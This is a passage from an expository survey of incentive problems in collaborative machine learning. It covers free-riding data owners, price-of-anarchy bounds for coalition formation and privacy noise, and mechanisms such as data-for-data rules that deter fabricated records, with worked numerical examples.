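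A single contributor needs about ln(1/δ)/(2ε) records, so the number grows in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.0001 it is nearly 15,000, while one record from each owner would still be enough if both contributed. One record each suffices only if δ is at least about 4ε. With ε = 0.01 and a stricter δ of 0.01, the two owners would need two records each, while one owner alone would need 228.

Labeling one record each is also an equilibrium, because neither owner could meet the target with only the other's record. The price of stability is therefore 1, and a coordinator could solve the problem by proposing this plan at the start. Without a coordinator, the owners may easily fail to reach this equilibrium. If they start with no data and take turns to decide, the first labels 149 records and the second then has no reason to label any.

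As with X, Y and Z, agreeing to move together wouldn't help once this has happened, unless Alice could pay Bob for his one record.

### Why the owners may never settle

Some accuracy-target games, like the earlier example in which three owners keep starting and stopping in turn, have no pure equilibrium. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) had already constructed a family of such games in *One for One, or All for All*. Rounding prevents a pure equilibrium in those games.

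Their three owners form a circle. Each meets its target if it and the neighbour on its left supply at least M records between them. In an equilibrium, no owner supplies more records than it needs to meet its target, so every neighbouring pair must supply exactly M. This requires each owner to supply M/2, which is impossible if M is odd. The example of Procaccia and colleagues is in effect the case M = 1.

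The problem is much less serious for larger datasets. If M is 501 and each owner supplies 251, no owner can save more than one record by changing their contribution. The owners might never settle completely, but this would barely affect the total cost.

Blum and colleagues also prove that a pure equilibrium exists if owners can contribute any amount, including fractions, and two conditions hold. An owner's own data must always improve its accuracy at some minimum rate, and other owners' data must not improve it faster than some maximum rate. A small change in the others' contributions then changes an owner's best response only slightly, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of contributions that no owner wants to change.

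### When a coordinator's proposal isn't enough

Procaccia and colleagues construct another game between Alice and Bob in which even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum. With ε = 0.01, Alice has 50 equally common kinds of case. At most one kind is abnormal, and the model has to learn which, if any. If one is abnormal, Alice has a 95% chance of finding it with 149 records. If none is abnormal, she has to see all 50 kinds to be sure, which takes about 340 records.

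Bob could help Alice, because 1% of his data is a kind of case that is abnormal exactly when at least one of her 50 kinds is. A single normal example of it would show that all 50 are normal. But Bob's target allows an error rate of 1%, so any model meets it, and he labels nothing in every equilibrium. Alice has to label 340 records by herself. If Bob labelled 299, enough to find an example of this kind with 95% probability, Alice would need to label only 149.

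Procaccia and colleagues give the ratio between the best equilibrium and the optimum as

(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / log(1/δ).

With δ = 0.05, the ratio is about 2.5 at ε = 0.01 and about 4.1 at ε = 0.0001. They call the price of stability unbounded because this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. It grows slowly, however, and making ε a hundred times smaller adds only about 1.5.

The formula also leaves out constants that matter at this scale. Under the joint plan, Alice supplies 149 records instead of 340, a reduction by a factor of 2.3, but Bob supplies 299. If all records cost the same, the joint plan's 448 records cost more than Alice's 340, so the selfish outcome is already the cheapest. The published ratio is roughly right only if Bob's records are almost free.

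| ε (with δ = 0.05) | Published formula | Ratio if Bob's records are almost free | Ratio if all records cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.000001 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Although the ratio grows slowly in this game, it can be arbitrarily large at a fixed ε in a simpler game in the same model, if unit costs differ. Suppose the model has to learn about only one kind of case, which makes up 2% of Alice's data and 1% of Bob's. Bob again needs nothing, so Alice labels 149 records. If her records cost €1 each and Bob's cost one cent, the equilibrium costs €149. A planner would have Bob label 299 records for €2.99, about a fiftieth of the price. Making Bob's records cheaper would raise the ratio further.

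The price of stability was 1 for X, Y and Z because the owner with the cheapest records also needed the result. Bob has cheap records but does not need the result, so he will not label them unless somebody pays him.

### A hospital and a hundred clinics

Blum and colleagues minimise the total number of records, which is equivalent to giving every owner the same unit cost. Their targets are for expected accuracy, so an owner accepts that an unlucky sample may produce a bad model as long as the average is good enough. They prove that even the best equilibrium can require on the order of √k times as many records as the optimum, where k is the number of owners.

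One of their examples, in which the benefits of records add up, can describe a general hospital and 100 specialist clinics in ten groups of ten. Every owner needs data worth at least 19 of its own records. A hospital record is worth a tenth as much to any clinic as one of the clinic's own. A clinic's record is worth a tenth as much to the hospital, and to each of the other nine clinics in its group, as one of their own.

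The total number of records is smallest when the hospital collects 190, which gives every clinic the equivalent of 19. But the hospital needs only 19 for itself, so it would cut back. The clinics would then have to collect their own data, and because that data would also meet the hospital's target, the hospital would stop collecting. In the only equilibrium, each clinic collects ten records and gets the equivalent of nine more from its group. The total is then 1,000 records, or 5.3 times the minimum. With 10,000 clinics in 100 groups of 100, the ratio would be about 50.

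Sharing the work equally is hardly any better. If the hospital and the clinics all collected the same amount, they would need about 960 records. Blum and colleagues prove more generally that the √k gap remains if the plan must be envy-free, meaning that no owner could swap workloads with a less burdened one and still meet its target.

They also show that in some coalitions selfishness does not increase the number of records needed. Let W_ij be the value to owner i of a record from owner j, and suppose that W_ij = W_ji, so that any two owners find each other's records equally useful. If all owners have the same target T and all contribute in an equilibrium, that equilibrium meets the target for every owner with as few records as possible.

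Let m_i be owner i's contribution in the equilibrium and n_i its contribution in any other plan that meets every target. The proof uses the sum of m_i × W_ij × n_j over all pairs i and j.

- Under the other plan, each owner i gets at least T, so the sum is at least T × (m_1 + … + m_k).
- In the equilibrium, each owner j gets exactly T, since otherwise it would cut back. Because W is symmetric, the sum is therefore exactly T × (n_1 + … + n_k).

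The other plan's total is therefore at least as large as the equilibrium's.

Every owner has to contribute if the others' data can never be enough to meet its accuracy target. This happens when an owner gains more from one of its own records than from one record from each of the other owners combined. Selfishness is therefore harmless in this setting when owners have very different data, although pooling also saves them less.

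In the clinic example, the result applies only to the clinics as a group, because the hospital contributes nothing. Their 1,000 records are the fewest they need without the hospital, so the entire loss comes from the hospital's unused data. The result also requires equal unit costs. X, Y and Z, whose unit costs differ, can all contribute and still overspend.

### Finding the cheapest plan

A coordinator who could dictate contributions would still have to compute the best ones. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given number of records is enough for a single owner is NP-hard. The difficulty grows with the number of candidate models the training algorithm chooses from.

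Each labelled record rules out the candidates that would have labelled it differently. Finding a few records that rule out every wrong candidate is a version of set cover, the NP-hard problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. The proof works only when the required probability of success is tiny, so that the problem is to decide whether any selection of the given size can succeed. The proof therefore doesn't show how hard the problem is at a realistic confidence level such as 95%.

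Procaccia and colleagues also offer an approximate method. Take two candidate models that disagree on more than a fraction ε of some owner's cases, and let p_i be the fraction of owner i's cases on which they disagree. The probability that no record exposes the difference is (1 − p_1)^(m_1) × … × (1 − p_k)^(m_k). With H candidates, the method requires this to be at most δ/H for every such pair, so that the total risk of keeping a bad candidate is at most δ. Taking logarithms turns the requirement into

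m_1 × ln(1/(1 − p_1)) + … + m_k × ln(1/(1 − p_k)) ≥ ln(H/δ).

This condition is linear in the contributions, so linear programming can quickly find the cheapest contributions that satisfy it. The coordinator needs only the disagreement rates, which each owner can calculate from its own data, so it doesn't have to see any records.

The resulting cost is at most ln(H/δ)/ln(1/δ) times the optimum, apart from rounding up to whole records. Any plan that meets the targets must keep the risk for each pair below δ. Multiplying all its contributions by this factor brings the risk below δ/H, so the scaled-up plan satisfies the linear program, and the program's solution costs no more than that plan. With H = 50 candidates and δ = 0.05, the factor is 2.3.

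That margin can be larger than the loss from selfishness. In the game where Bob can clear all of Alice's cases at once, with equal unit costs and ε = 0.0001, the linear program assigns about 57,600 records to Alice and none to Bob. This allocation is almost the same as the one reached without a coordinator, and it costs about 1.3 times the optimum. The program counts 5,000 possible abnormal kinds as separate risks that Alice must guard against, although one record from Bob could remove them all.

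Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on handwriting data with 5 to 50 candidate models, few enough to find the optimum by search. The linear program's plans used 1.7 to 4.2 times as many records as the optimum. With 15 candidates the ratio was 3.9, but the theorem's upper bound at δ = 0.05 is only 1.9. The test presumably used a much more lenient δ, unless rounding small contributions up to whole records inflated the ratio. An analyst who used such a plan as the benchmark would underestimate the price of anarchy by the same factor.

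For an infinite class of models, the bound also grows with the square of the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, so it is too loose to be very informative about large neural networks.

### How much coordination can save

In a pure equilibrium, no selfish owner labels more data than it would need if it trained alone. If k owners would each need the same amount alone, together they label at most k times that amount.

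Owners who coordinate can meet their targets with far less data. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) showed that k owners need only on the order of ln k times the data that one owner needs, if each may end up with its own model. Its method for a single shared model needed on the order of (ln k)² times the data for one owner. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) reduced this to the order of ln k and proved that in some cases no method can avoid an overhead of that order. For 100 owners, ln k is about 4.6, but the actual multiple may differ because the theorems describe only how fast the requirement grows.

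These results assume that some candidate model labels every case correctly. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) covers the harder situation in which none does, and the aim is to come within ε of the best available model. The number of records needed grows roughly as (d + k)/ε², where d is the VC dimension. If d is much larger than k, serving all k owners takes little more data than serving one.

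These figures are guarantees for the worst possible data, not prices of anarchy. The optimum for a particular coalition may be much lower, as it was when Alice and Bob needed one record each.

Methods that reach such low totals may also require more from owners than they would willingly give. Blum and colleagues tested this in the 2021 paper with four simulated owners, each holding 1,600 images of handwritten letters for training. Two had easy images and two had hard ones, and all wanted 70% accuracy. The researchers first used federated averaging, a standard algorithm in which all the owners contribute equally. When everyone contributed fully, all four owners met their targets by the tenth pass through the data in all 100 runs. An owner who cut its contribution to a quarter while the others contributed fully still had a 94% chance of meeting its target by then. No owner training alone reached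 70% with half its data or less, so the one who cut back was relying on the others.

The researchers then tried an algorithm that tests the shared model on each owner's cases after every round and requests more data from owners still below target. An owner that cut its contribution to a quarter under this algorithm had only a 45% chance of reaching 70% accuracy. The experiment measures one owner's incentive to cut back but does not show how much data the group would collect if every owner did so.

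Owners can also contribute less by leaving early. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that they are likely to quit once the model is good enough for them, which can leave the rest with more work. If nobody who stays has data similar to a departed owner's, the final model may perform poorly for some owners.

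## Choosing whether to join, and with whom

In most of the models so far, a coalition's members are fixed and decide only how much data to supply. Real owners may also be able to stay out, leave, or choose between several coalitions. Game theorists call this a hedonic game if each player cares only about who else is in its own coalition. Aziz and Savani (2016) ask in *Hedonic games* which coalitions will form and which would be better for society. The price of anarchy measures how much worse for society the coalitions that form can be than the best possible ones.

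### Who may move, and who may object

A grouping puts every owner in exactly one coalition, which may consist of that owner alone. The standard tests of whether a grouping will last differ in who can move and who can object:

- **Nash stability:** no single owner would gain by moving to another coalition or by working alone. Coalitions can't turn newcomers away.
- **Individual stability:** no single owner would gain by working alone or by moving to a coalition that would accept it. A coalition accepts a newcomer if no member would be worse off.
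- **Core stability:** no set of owners would all gain by leaving their coalitions and forming a new one together.

If an owner wants to join a coalition that would refuse it, the grouping is not Nash stable but may still be individually stable. If all four owners in two pairs would rather swap partners, the grouping is not core stable, but it may still be Nash stable because no owner can make the swap by moving alone.

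Under all of these tests, an owner can leave a coalition without the consent of the remaining members. Hasan mentions a stricter rule, contractual individual stability, under which they must also consent.

Sometimes no grouping is stable. Suppose P wants to work with Q, but Q wants to work alone. If Q can't refuse, P joins, Q leaves, P follows, and so on. Letting Q refuse solves the problem here, but not in every game. Brandl, Brandt and Strobel show that when players judge a coalition by the average value they place on its members, there may be no stable grouping under any of the three definitions.

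### Pooling with owners who are different

Suppose several hospitals each want to estimate the average recovery time of their own patients. Pooling records gives each hospital a larger sample, but the other hospitals' patients may recover faster or slower than its own. Donahue and Kleinberg model this trade-off for owners who hold a fixed number of records and choose only whom to pool them with.

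Let v be the average variance of the records within one owner's data, and d the variance of the true averages across owners. A coalition with N records averages all of them, and each member uses the result. The expected squared error of owner j, who has n_j records, is

v/N + d × [(N − n_j)² + Σ n_i²]/N²,

where the sum is over the other members. The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the pool grows. The second is the expected squared difference between the owner's true average and the average that the pool is estimating. An owner working alone has no such difference, so its error is v/n_j.

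If k owners have n records each, the formula simplifies to d + (v/n − d)/k. Each new member reduces everyone's error if n is below v/d and increases it if n is above. Owners therefore want partners only when they have little data themselves.

The group's cost counts only errors, each weighted by the owner's number of records. This weighting makes sense for hospitals if each record stands for a patient. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest that an unweighted sum might suit mobile phones better, since each phone belongs to one person however much that person types.

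### A clinic and two hospitals

Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with v = 10 and d = 1, so v/d is 10. The three owners, say a clinic, a town hospital and a city hospital, have 1, 8 and 15 records.

| Grouping | Clinic's error | Town hospital's error | City hospital's error | Group's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 10 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 30.00 |
| Town and city together | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 | 30.43 |
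| Clinic and city together | 2.383 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 21.88 |
| Clinic and town together | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.78 |
| All together | 1.837 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.92 |

(The published table has 1.834 for the clinic's error in the last row, but the formula gives 1.837.)

The optimal grouping puts the clinic with the town hospital. It is not stable, because the clinic and the city hospital would both gain if the clinic joined the city hospital instead. After the clinic moves, nobody wants to move again. If the town hospital joined them, its error would rise from 1.250 to 1.253. The grouping of the clinic with the city hospital is the only individually stable one, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 21.875/21.778, or 1.0045.

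Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an owner working alone wants to join a coalition exactly when joining would lower the group's total cost, and that a member wants to leave and work alone exactly when leaving would lower it. Selfishness therefore does no harm in these moves, but it can when an owner switches from one coalition to another, because the owner ignores the effect on the partners it leaves behind. In this example, the clinic and the city hospital reduce their combined cost by 0.82, but the town hospital's cost rises by 0.91.

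If the clinic needed the town hospital's consent to leave, the cheapest grouping would be stable. Grouping all three together would also be stable, because the clinic would refuse to let either hospital leave. The price of stability would fall to 1, but the price of anarchy would rise to 1.006.

A coordinator can find the lowest-cost grouping without checking every possibility. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that it can start with the smallest owner and add the others in increasing order of size, stopping when the next one would be better off alone. In this example, the clinic and the town hospital form a group, and the city hospital stays on its own.

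### When stable groupings are optimal

If every owner has at least v/d records, nobody can do better than working alone. Every individually stable or core-stable grouping is then optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1.

If every owner has at most v/d records, the lowest-cost grouping is a single coalition of everyone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that this grouping is core stable, so the price of stability is 1. Higher-cost groupings may still be individually stable if owners have different numbers of records. If they all have the same number, below v/d, this cannot happen under the simplified formula, because every owner wants to be in a larger coalition and every coalition accepts newcomers.

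Stability rules out some very bad outcomes. Suppose 100 owners have one record each, with v and d as before. Their total cost is 1,000 if they work alone and 109 if they pool their data. If they have 1,000 records each, the total is still 1,000 if they work alone but 99,010 if they pool. Donahue and Kleinberg show that either arrangement can be arbitrarily far from optimal, but in both of these examples the owners would voluntarily abandon the bad one.

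### Why the ratio never exceeds 9

Donahue and Kleinberg's main theorem is that the price of anarchy under individual stability is at most 9, for any number of owners of any sizes. The proof compares the most each owner can contribute to the group's cost in a stable grouping with the least it can contribute in any grouping.

An owner with n records can always work alone, with an error of v/n. In a stable grouping, it therefore contributes at most n × v/n = v to the group's cost.

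The lower limit on an owner's error depends on how many records it has. An owner with fewer than about v/(2d) records cannot get its error below d. Even with unlimited data from other owners, it would learn only the average across all of them, and the expected squared difference between that average and its own is d. For a larger owner, pooling can at best halve the error.

| Owner's number of records | Highest cost when stable | Lowest possible cost | Ratio at most |
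|---|---|---|---|
| At least about half of v/d | v | v/2 | 2 |
| Between a ninth and half of v/d | v | dn, which is at least v/9 | 9 |
| Less than a ninth of v/d, with partners who hold at least a third of v/d | 7.25dn | dn | 7.25 |

This leaves owners with very little data whose partners also have little. Working alone would be so bad for them that the limit of v is of little use. But if there were two such coalitions, the largest member of one would want to move to the other, and everyone there would welcome the move. A stable grouping therefore has at most one such coalition, and its total cost is less than 1.5v.

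If no owner has more than v/(3d) records, such a coalition can be stable only if it includes everyone, and that grouping is optimal. Otherwise, some owner has more. In a stable grouping, this owner and the tiny owners' coalition together cost at most 2.5v. In the optimal grouping, this owner alone costs at least v/3, so the ratio for this part is at most 7.5. Each part of the total is at most nine times its optimal cost, so the total is too.

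### How close to 9 can it get?

Donahue and Kleinberg do not claim that the bound of 9 is tight, and the three-owner example is the only one they give with a ratio above 1. Hasan still cited 9 as the known bound in July 2026. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) proves a tight bound, but on how much error rates can differ between members of a coalition.

The same proof gives a bound of about 7.4 with more careful arithmetic. The error of the tiny owners in the table's last row is at most 5d, not 7.25d, so the boundary between tiny and medium-sized owners can move from v/(9d) to v/(7.4d). This lowers the ratio for medium-sized owners to 7.4, and the remaining case also comes to about 7.4.

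But the ratio can be much higher than 1.0045. Suppose v = 100 and d = 1, and there are 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each and 9,000 clinics with one record each. The optimal grouping has each hospital working alone and all the clinics working together, at a cost of 19,099. If each hospital instead partners with 90 clinics, the cost is about 27,900, or 1.46 times the optimum.

This grouping is individually stable. The hospitals do very slightly better than they would alone, and the clinics do far better. A clinic would gain a little by moving to another hospital, but a 91st clinic would increase that hospital's error, so the hospital would refuse. Larger versions of the example bring the ratio close to 1.5. The worst case is therefore between 1.5 and 7.4.

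Whether this grouping is stable depends on the definition of stability. It is not Nash stable, because clinics would keep moving if hospitals could not refuse them. It is not core stable either, because the clinics could all leave together and nearly halve their errors, from 1.99 to 1.01. In this example, a coordinator could remove the whole loss by introducing the clinics to one another.

### Joining with noisy data

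In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, an owner that joins a coalition contributes all its data at full quality. Bassily and colleagues let owners choose both whether to join and how much noise to add to protect their privacy. Their model has only one coalition, each owner has one record, and everyone wants to estimate the same average.

They measure privacy by differential privacy. A procedure is ε-differentially private for a person if changing that person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, no result becomes more than about 11% likelier, so an observer learns little about the person. With ε = 1, a result can become 2.7 times as likely. An owner whose data is a value between 0 and 1 can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding Laplace noise with variance 2/ε², so halving ε quadruples the variance. Later calculations on the noisy value cannot weaken the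 guarantee.

An owner that stays out has only its own record, so its cost is the variance of a single value, σ². In a coalition of k owners, member i bears a cost of

σ²/k + (2/k²) × Σ(1/ε_j²) + c_i × k^α × ε_i.

The first two terms are the variance of the shared estimate, and the last is the owner's privacy cost. An owner with a higher c_i cares more about privacy. The exponent α, between −1 and 1, describes how the privacy cost changes with the size of the coalition:

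- α = −1 suits a system that reveals only the combined result, so that each person's data hides among everyone else's.
- α = 0 suits a system in which others see each noisy value, but having more members does no further harm.
- α = 1 suits a coalition in which every member is a potential snoop or source of leaks.

An owner choosing ε for itself weighs its privacy cost against its own error. Setting the derivative of its cost to zero gives ε = (4/(c_i × k^(2+α)))^(1/3). A planner also counts the error that the noise causes the other k − 1 members, which gives ε = (4/(c_i × k^(1+α)))^(1/3). Selfish owners therefore choose an ε smaller than the planner's by a factor of k^(1/3), so their noise has k^(2/3) times the variance.

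The earlier example with three owners and a fixed membership has c_i = 1 and α = 0. Selfish owners choose ε = 0.76 instead of the planner's 1.10, which raises the variance of the estimate from 0.88 to 1.48 and the social cost from 5.95 to 6.72.

### What happens in large groups

Bassily and colleagues work out how fast the social cost grows with the number of owners, n, when n is large. They assume that each owner's c_i stays within fixed limits. The rates follow from the two formulas for ε.

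If a planner runs a single coalition of all n owners, each owner's error from noise and privacy cost are both proportional to n^((2α−1)/3). Both shrink as n grows if α is below 1/2. The social cost, which is the total over all n owners, grows like n^(2(α+1)/3).

If the owners choose their own noise, the privacy cost is lower, but the error from noise is proportional to n^((2α+1)/3). The error shrinks as n grows only if α is below −1/2, and the social cost then grows like n^(2(α+2)/3). If α is above −1/2, the error of a coalition of all owners eventually exceeds σ², so owners leave. The social cost then grows in proportion to n, as it would if nobody shared anything.

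Dividing the selfish cost by the planner's cost gives the price of stability.

| α | Planner's social cost | Best stable social cost | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1/2 | n^(2(α+1)/3) | n^(2(α+2)/3) | n^(2/3) |
| From −1/2 to 1/2 | n^(2(α+1)/3) | n | n^((1−2α)/3) |
| Above 1/2 | n | n | constant |

These rates match those in Bassily and colleagues' comparison of the mechanisms, where they find the same rates for the variance of the estimate. They count the outcome as no sharing when no coalition is stable.

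The rates leave out constants, which can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 people each have a privacy cost of c = 0.01 and want to know how the population answers a yes/no question. If the population is evenly split, σ² is 0.25, and the social cost without sharing is 250.

| α | Planner's social cost | Best stable social cost | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.36 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 0 | 11.3 | 250 | 22 |
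| 1 | 249.9 | 250 | 1.00 |

When α is −1, the price of stability is 11, yet the selfish coalition achieves almost 99% of the possible saving. When α is 1, the price of stability is almost exactly 1 because even a planner can hardly help. The best coalition has five members, and the other 995 owners work alone. Bassily and colleagues give an upper limit of 4/3 for large groups when α is above 1/2, but the ratio approaches 1 as the group grows, because a planner can help only a limited number of owners.

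All these figures describe the best stable outcome. Nobody can start a coalition alone, so nobody sharing is always an equilibrium. If that equilibrium is included, the price of anarchy for α = −1 is 250/0.36, or nearly 700.

### When newcomers spoil the coalition

When α = 0, a coalition that helps its members can grow until it no longer does. If 13 people shared their data, each would have a cost of about 0.12, less than half of what they would have alone. But a 14th person would also gain by joining, and so would many others.

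Bassily and colleagues use two definitions of stability. One is Nash stability, which assumes that members keep the same noise levels when a newcomer arrives. If all owners have the same privacy cost, only a coalition that includes everyone can be Nash stable. Here that coalition is not stable, because each member would have a cost of 0.37.

Their other definition, robust stability, assumes that everyone readjusts their noise after a newcomer joins. The newcomer can join unless someone in the enlarged coalition would then be worse off than working alone. Members can't object merely because they were better off before. In this example, the coalition keeps accepting people until it has 303 members, each with a cost of 0.2499 instead of 0.25.

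Individual stability would let the original 13 refuse the 14th. If the 1,000 people could also form many coalitions of this size, which the model does not allow, their social cost would be about 120 instead of 250. That is still more than ten times what a planner could achieve with one large coalition, and it would still grow in proportion to n. This calculation supports Bassily and colleagues' argument that their main results are not due to the choice of stability notion.

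### Letting a coordinator set the noise

Bassily and colleagues also study a partly centralised mechanism, in which a coordinator sets one ε for all members and each owner decides whether to join on those terms. They prove that the price of stability under this mechanism is bounded by a constant for every α, for both the social cost and the variance.

With 1,000 people and α = 0, the coordinator would set ε at 0.74. Each person's cost would be about 0.011, far below the 0.25 they would have alone, so everyone would join voluntarily. If members of the same coalition each chose their own ε, they would pick 0.074, and the noise would have 100 times the variance. People leave the fully decentralised coalition because the others' noise has made it useless, so they have no reason to leave once the coordinator sets the noise level.

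For large groups with α below 1/2, Bassily and colleagues bound the remaining loss by (c_max/c_min)^(2/3), where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest privacy costs. If the highest cost is eight times the lowest, the bound is 4. The actual loss can be much smaller. If half the owners have a cost of 1 and the other half a cost of 8, using a single ε instead of a personal one for each owner raises the social cost by only about 9%.

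In a small group, the best common ε may drive an owner away. Bassily and colleagues give an example with σ² = 1, α = 0 and five owners, four with a privacy cost of 0.1 and one with 0.4. The best common ε is 1.71, but the fifth owner's cost would then be 1.02, so it would rather work alone. The coordinator could keep all five by lowering ε to 1.6, which would raise the social cost only from 3.05 to 3.06.

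The coordinator needs good estimates of the owners' privacy costs to choose ε well. Bassily and colleagues assume that everybody knows these costs, and leave how to get owners to report them truthfully to future work. The coordinator must also be able to check that owners add no more noise than agreed. Bassily and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that can verify this without revealing the data.

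### Why one ratio has a limit and the other grows

The two models differ even more than their results suggest, because Donahue and Kleinberg's bound of 9 holds for the worst stable grouping, while Bassily and colleagues' ratios grow even for the best stable coalition.

The main reason is that owners in Donahue and Kleinberg's model can't free-ride by joining a coalition and then contributing less, though they can still choose partners in a way that is bad for the group. In the model of Bassily and colleagues, owners can free-ride by adding noise, and their incentive to do so grows with the size of the coalition. Removing this option is enough to bring the ratio down to a constant, even though owners can still leave.

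The growth rate also matches that of the public-good games in which owners choose how precise their data should be. With fixed membership and identical owners, the ratio in the model of Bassily and colleagues is (n + 2)/(3n^(1/3)), ignoring the small σ² term, or about 33 for 1,000 owners. The formula for identical owners in those games gives the same ratio when the disclosure cost is proportional to the square root of precision, as it is for a privacy cost proportional to ε.

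Letting owners leave can reduce this ratio. With α = 0, the ratio for the 1,000 people is about 33 if they have to stay but can choose their own noise, and 22 if they can also leave, because working alone is better than using a very noisy estimate.

The outside option matters in Donahue and Kleinberg's proof too, where it limits each owner's error to at most v. The proof compares this with a lower limit. For all but the largest owners, the differences between owners keep the error from falling below d, even in the best grouping. In the model of Bassily and colleagues, everyone estimates the same average, so a planner can bring the error close to zero, and selfish owners can do much worse by comparison.

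However, a constant ratio does not depend on such differences. If d were zero in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, every owner would want the largest possible pool, every coalition would welcome newcomers, and the only stable grouping would be the optimal one. The assumption that owners already have their data matters more. If they could decide how much to collect after joining, they could free-ride again, and the bound of 9 would no longer apply.

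## What payments and sharing rules do to the gap

In most of the games so far, every owner receives the full result regardless of what it contributes. A coordinator can change this by announcing a rule in advance, such as giving the pooled data only to contributors or paying them. The rule doesn't change the lowest achievable cost, but it changes the owners' best responses and therefore the equilibria. In an earlier example, a rule that let the coordinator fix the privacy noise turned a growing ratio into a bounded one.

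With records at €1 each, the 25 identical hospitals collect 60 records under plain pooling, at a social cost of €1,560. A planner would collect 300 records, at a social cost of €600. A hospital working alone bears a cost of €120.

### Data in return for data

Suppose the coordinator shares the pool only with hospitals that submit at least 12 records each, their equal share of the planner's total. A hospital that submits 12 pays €12 for its records and bears €12 in errors. One that submits fewer has to work alone, which costs at least €120. Every hospital therefore submits 12, and the social cost is optimal. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) proves that this works for any group of identical owners, as long as nobody can invent data. If the hospitals submit everything they collect, there is no other equilibrium, so the price of anarchy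 is also 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a more gradual rule. An owner that contributes no more data than it would collect alone receives a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that amount, each extra record brings an improvement worth slightly more than the record costs, until the owner has the full pooled model. In equilibrium every owner contributes enough to receive the full model, so the coordinator never has to hand out a worse one.

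Karimireddy and colleagues' rule ends free-riding, but it is designed to collect as much data as possible, so it keeps rewarding extra records until the owners are no better off than they would be alone. Each of the 25 hospitals would collect about 119 records. Errors would then cost each hospital only €1.21, but the social cost would be €3,000, five times the optimum and nearly twice the cost of plain pooling. The people who use the more accurate model would benefit, which may be what a government wants from makers of self-driving cars, but a ratio based on the owners' costs does not count that benefit.

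The rule can also start projects that no owner would attempt alone, because the owners in effect share the cost. Collecting nothing is still an equilibrium in that case, but the coordinator can rule it out by promising to supply some data itself. The coordinator has to know or be able to verify each owner's unit cost.

### Guarding against invented data

Under either rule, a hospital could submit invented records. If one of the 25 made up its 12 records and ignored them in its own analysis, it would still get 288 genuine records from the others, and its cost would fall from €24 to €12.50. The other hospitals' estimates would be worse. Checking whether the records look plausible is not enough, because a hospital can collect a few real ones and generate the rest from them.

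Chen and colleagues designed a mechanism that makes this unprofitable. For each hospital, the coordinator draws a random sample of 12 records from the other hospitals' data and returns it unchanged. It adds random noise to the remaining 276 records before returning them. The variance of the noise is proportional to the squared difference between the average of the hospital's submission and the average of the sample. The mechanism uses the sample average because nobody knows the true one. If a hospital has collected few real records, its submitted average is more likely to be far from the sample average, so it tends to get noisier data back.

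Chen and colleagues prove that the owners are in equilibrium when each collects its planned amount of data, submits it unaltered and gives the noisy records less weight in its estimate. No owner does worse than it would alone, and the social cost is at most twice the optimum. Some of the optimum is lost because honest hospitals' averages also differ by chance, so they receive some noise too. With 25 hospitals, each one's error cost is about €32 instead of €12 under the formulas, which makes the social cost about 1.85 times the optimum.

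The factor of 2 applies to the equilibrium that the coordinator recommends, so it bounds the price of stability, not the price of anarchy. The mechanism improves on plain pooling only when there are ten or more owners. With up to four owners, it just pools the data. With five, its ratio is about 1.55, compared with 1.34 for plain pooling.

Owners are easier to control when they must accept the coordinator's estimate, as happens when a server installs a finished model on their devices. Chen and colleagues show that in this case a similar mechanism gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

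All of this assumes that the owners sample the same population. A hospital whose patients really recover slowly would look like one that had invented its records, and would get noisier data in return.

### When one owner has the cheapest records

A planner can divide the work equally at no extra expense if all owners have the same unit cost. When unit costs differ, the cheapest plan gives all the work to the owner with the lowest unit cost. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* that this owner may then prefer to leave. In the three-hospital example, hospital A would bear a cost of €139 under the cheapest plan but only €120 alone. Under the best plan that A would accept, A supplies about 78 records and B about 7. The social cost of that plan is €219, compared with €208 for the cheapest plan and €240 for plain pooling.

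Clinton and colleagues use the best voluntary plan as their benchmark and look for a mechanism that comes close to it without trusting the owners. But a coordinator can check one owner's data only against the data of others. If one owner collects nearly everything, there is little to check it against, so owners with expensive data may have to collect more than the benchmark plan requires. With m owners, the mechanism's cost is at most on the order of √m times the benchmark. For some combinations of costs, no mechanism has an equilibrium that improves on that order.

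If costs are similar, the guarantee improves to a factor of 8. This bound is still loose, because with identical owners, plain pooling stays below a factor of 8 until there are about 250 of them.

A coordinator might want honesty to be each owner's best choice whatever the others do. Clinton and colleagues prove that under any mechanism with this property, every owner's cost is at least half what it would be working alone. For the 25 hospitals, that means a social cost of at least €1,500, or 2.5 times the optimum.

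### Swapping records one for one

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* proposes a simpler contract for owners who can't pay each other. Each pair of owners swaps records one for one, up to the number the smaller contributor has collected. An owner that cuts back by one record therefore also loses a record from every partner that has at least as many.

Suppose the 25 hospitals each collect 12 records. If one collected only 11, it would end up with 25 fewer records. At that size each record is worth about 4 cents to it, so it would lose €1, exactly what it would save by collecting one fewer. Collecting a 13th record would bring in nothing from the others, because they have only 12 to swap. The optimal plan is therefore an equilibrium.

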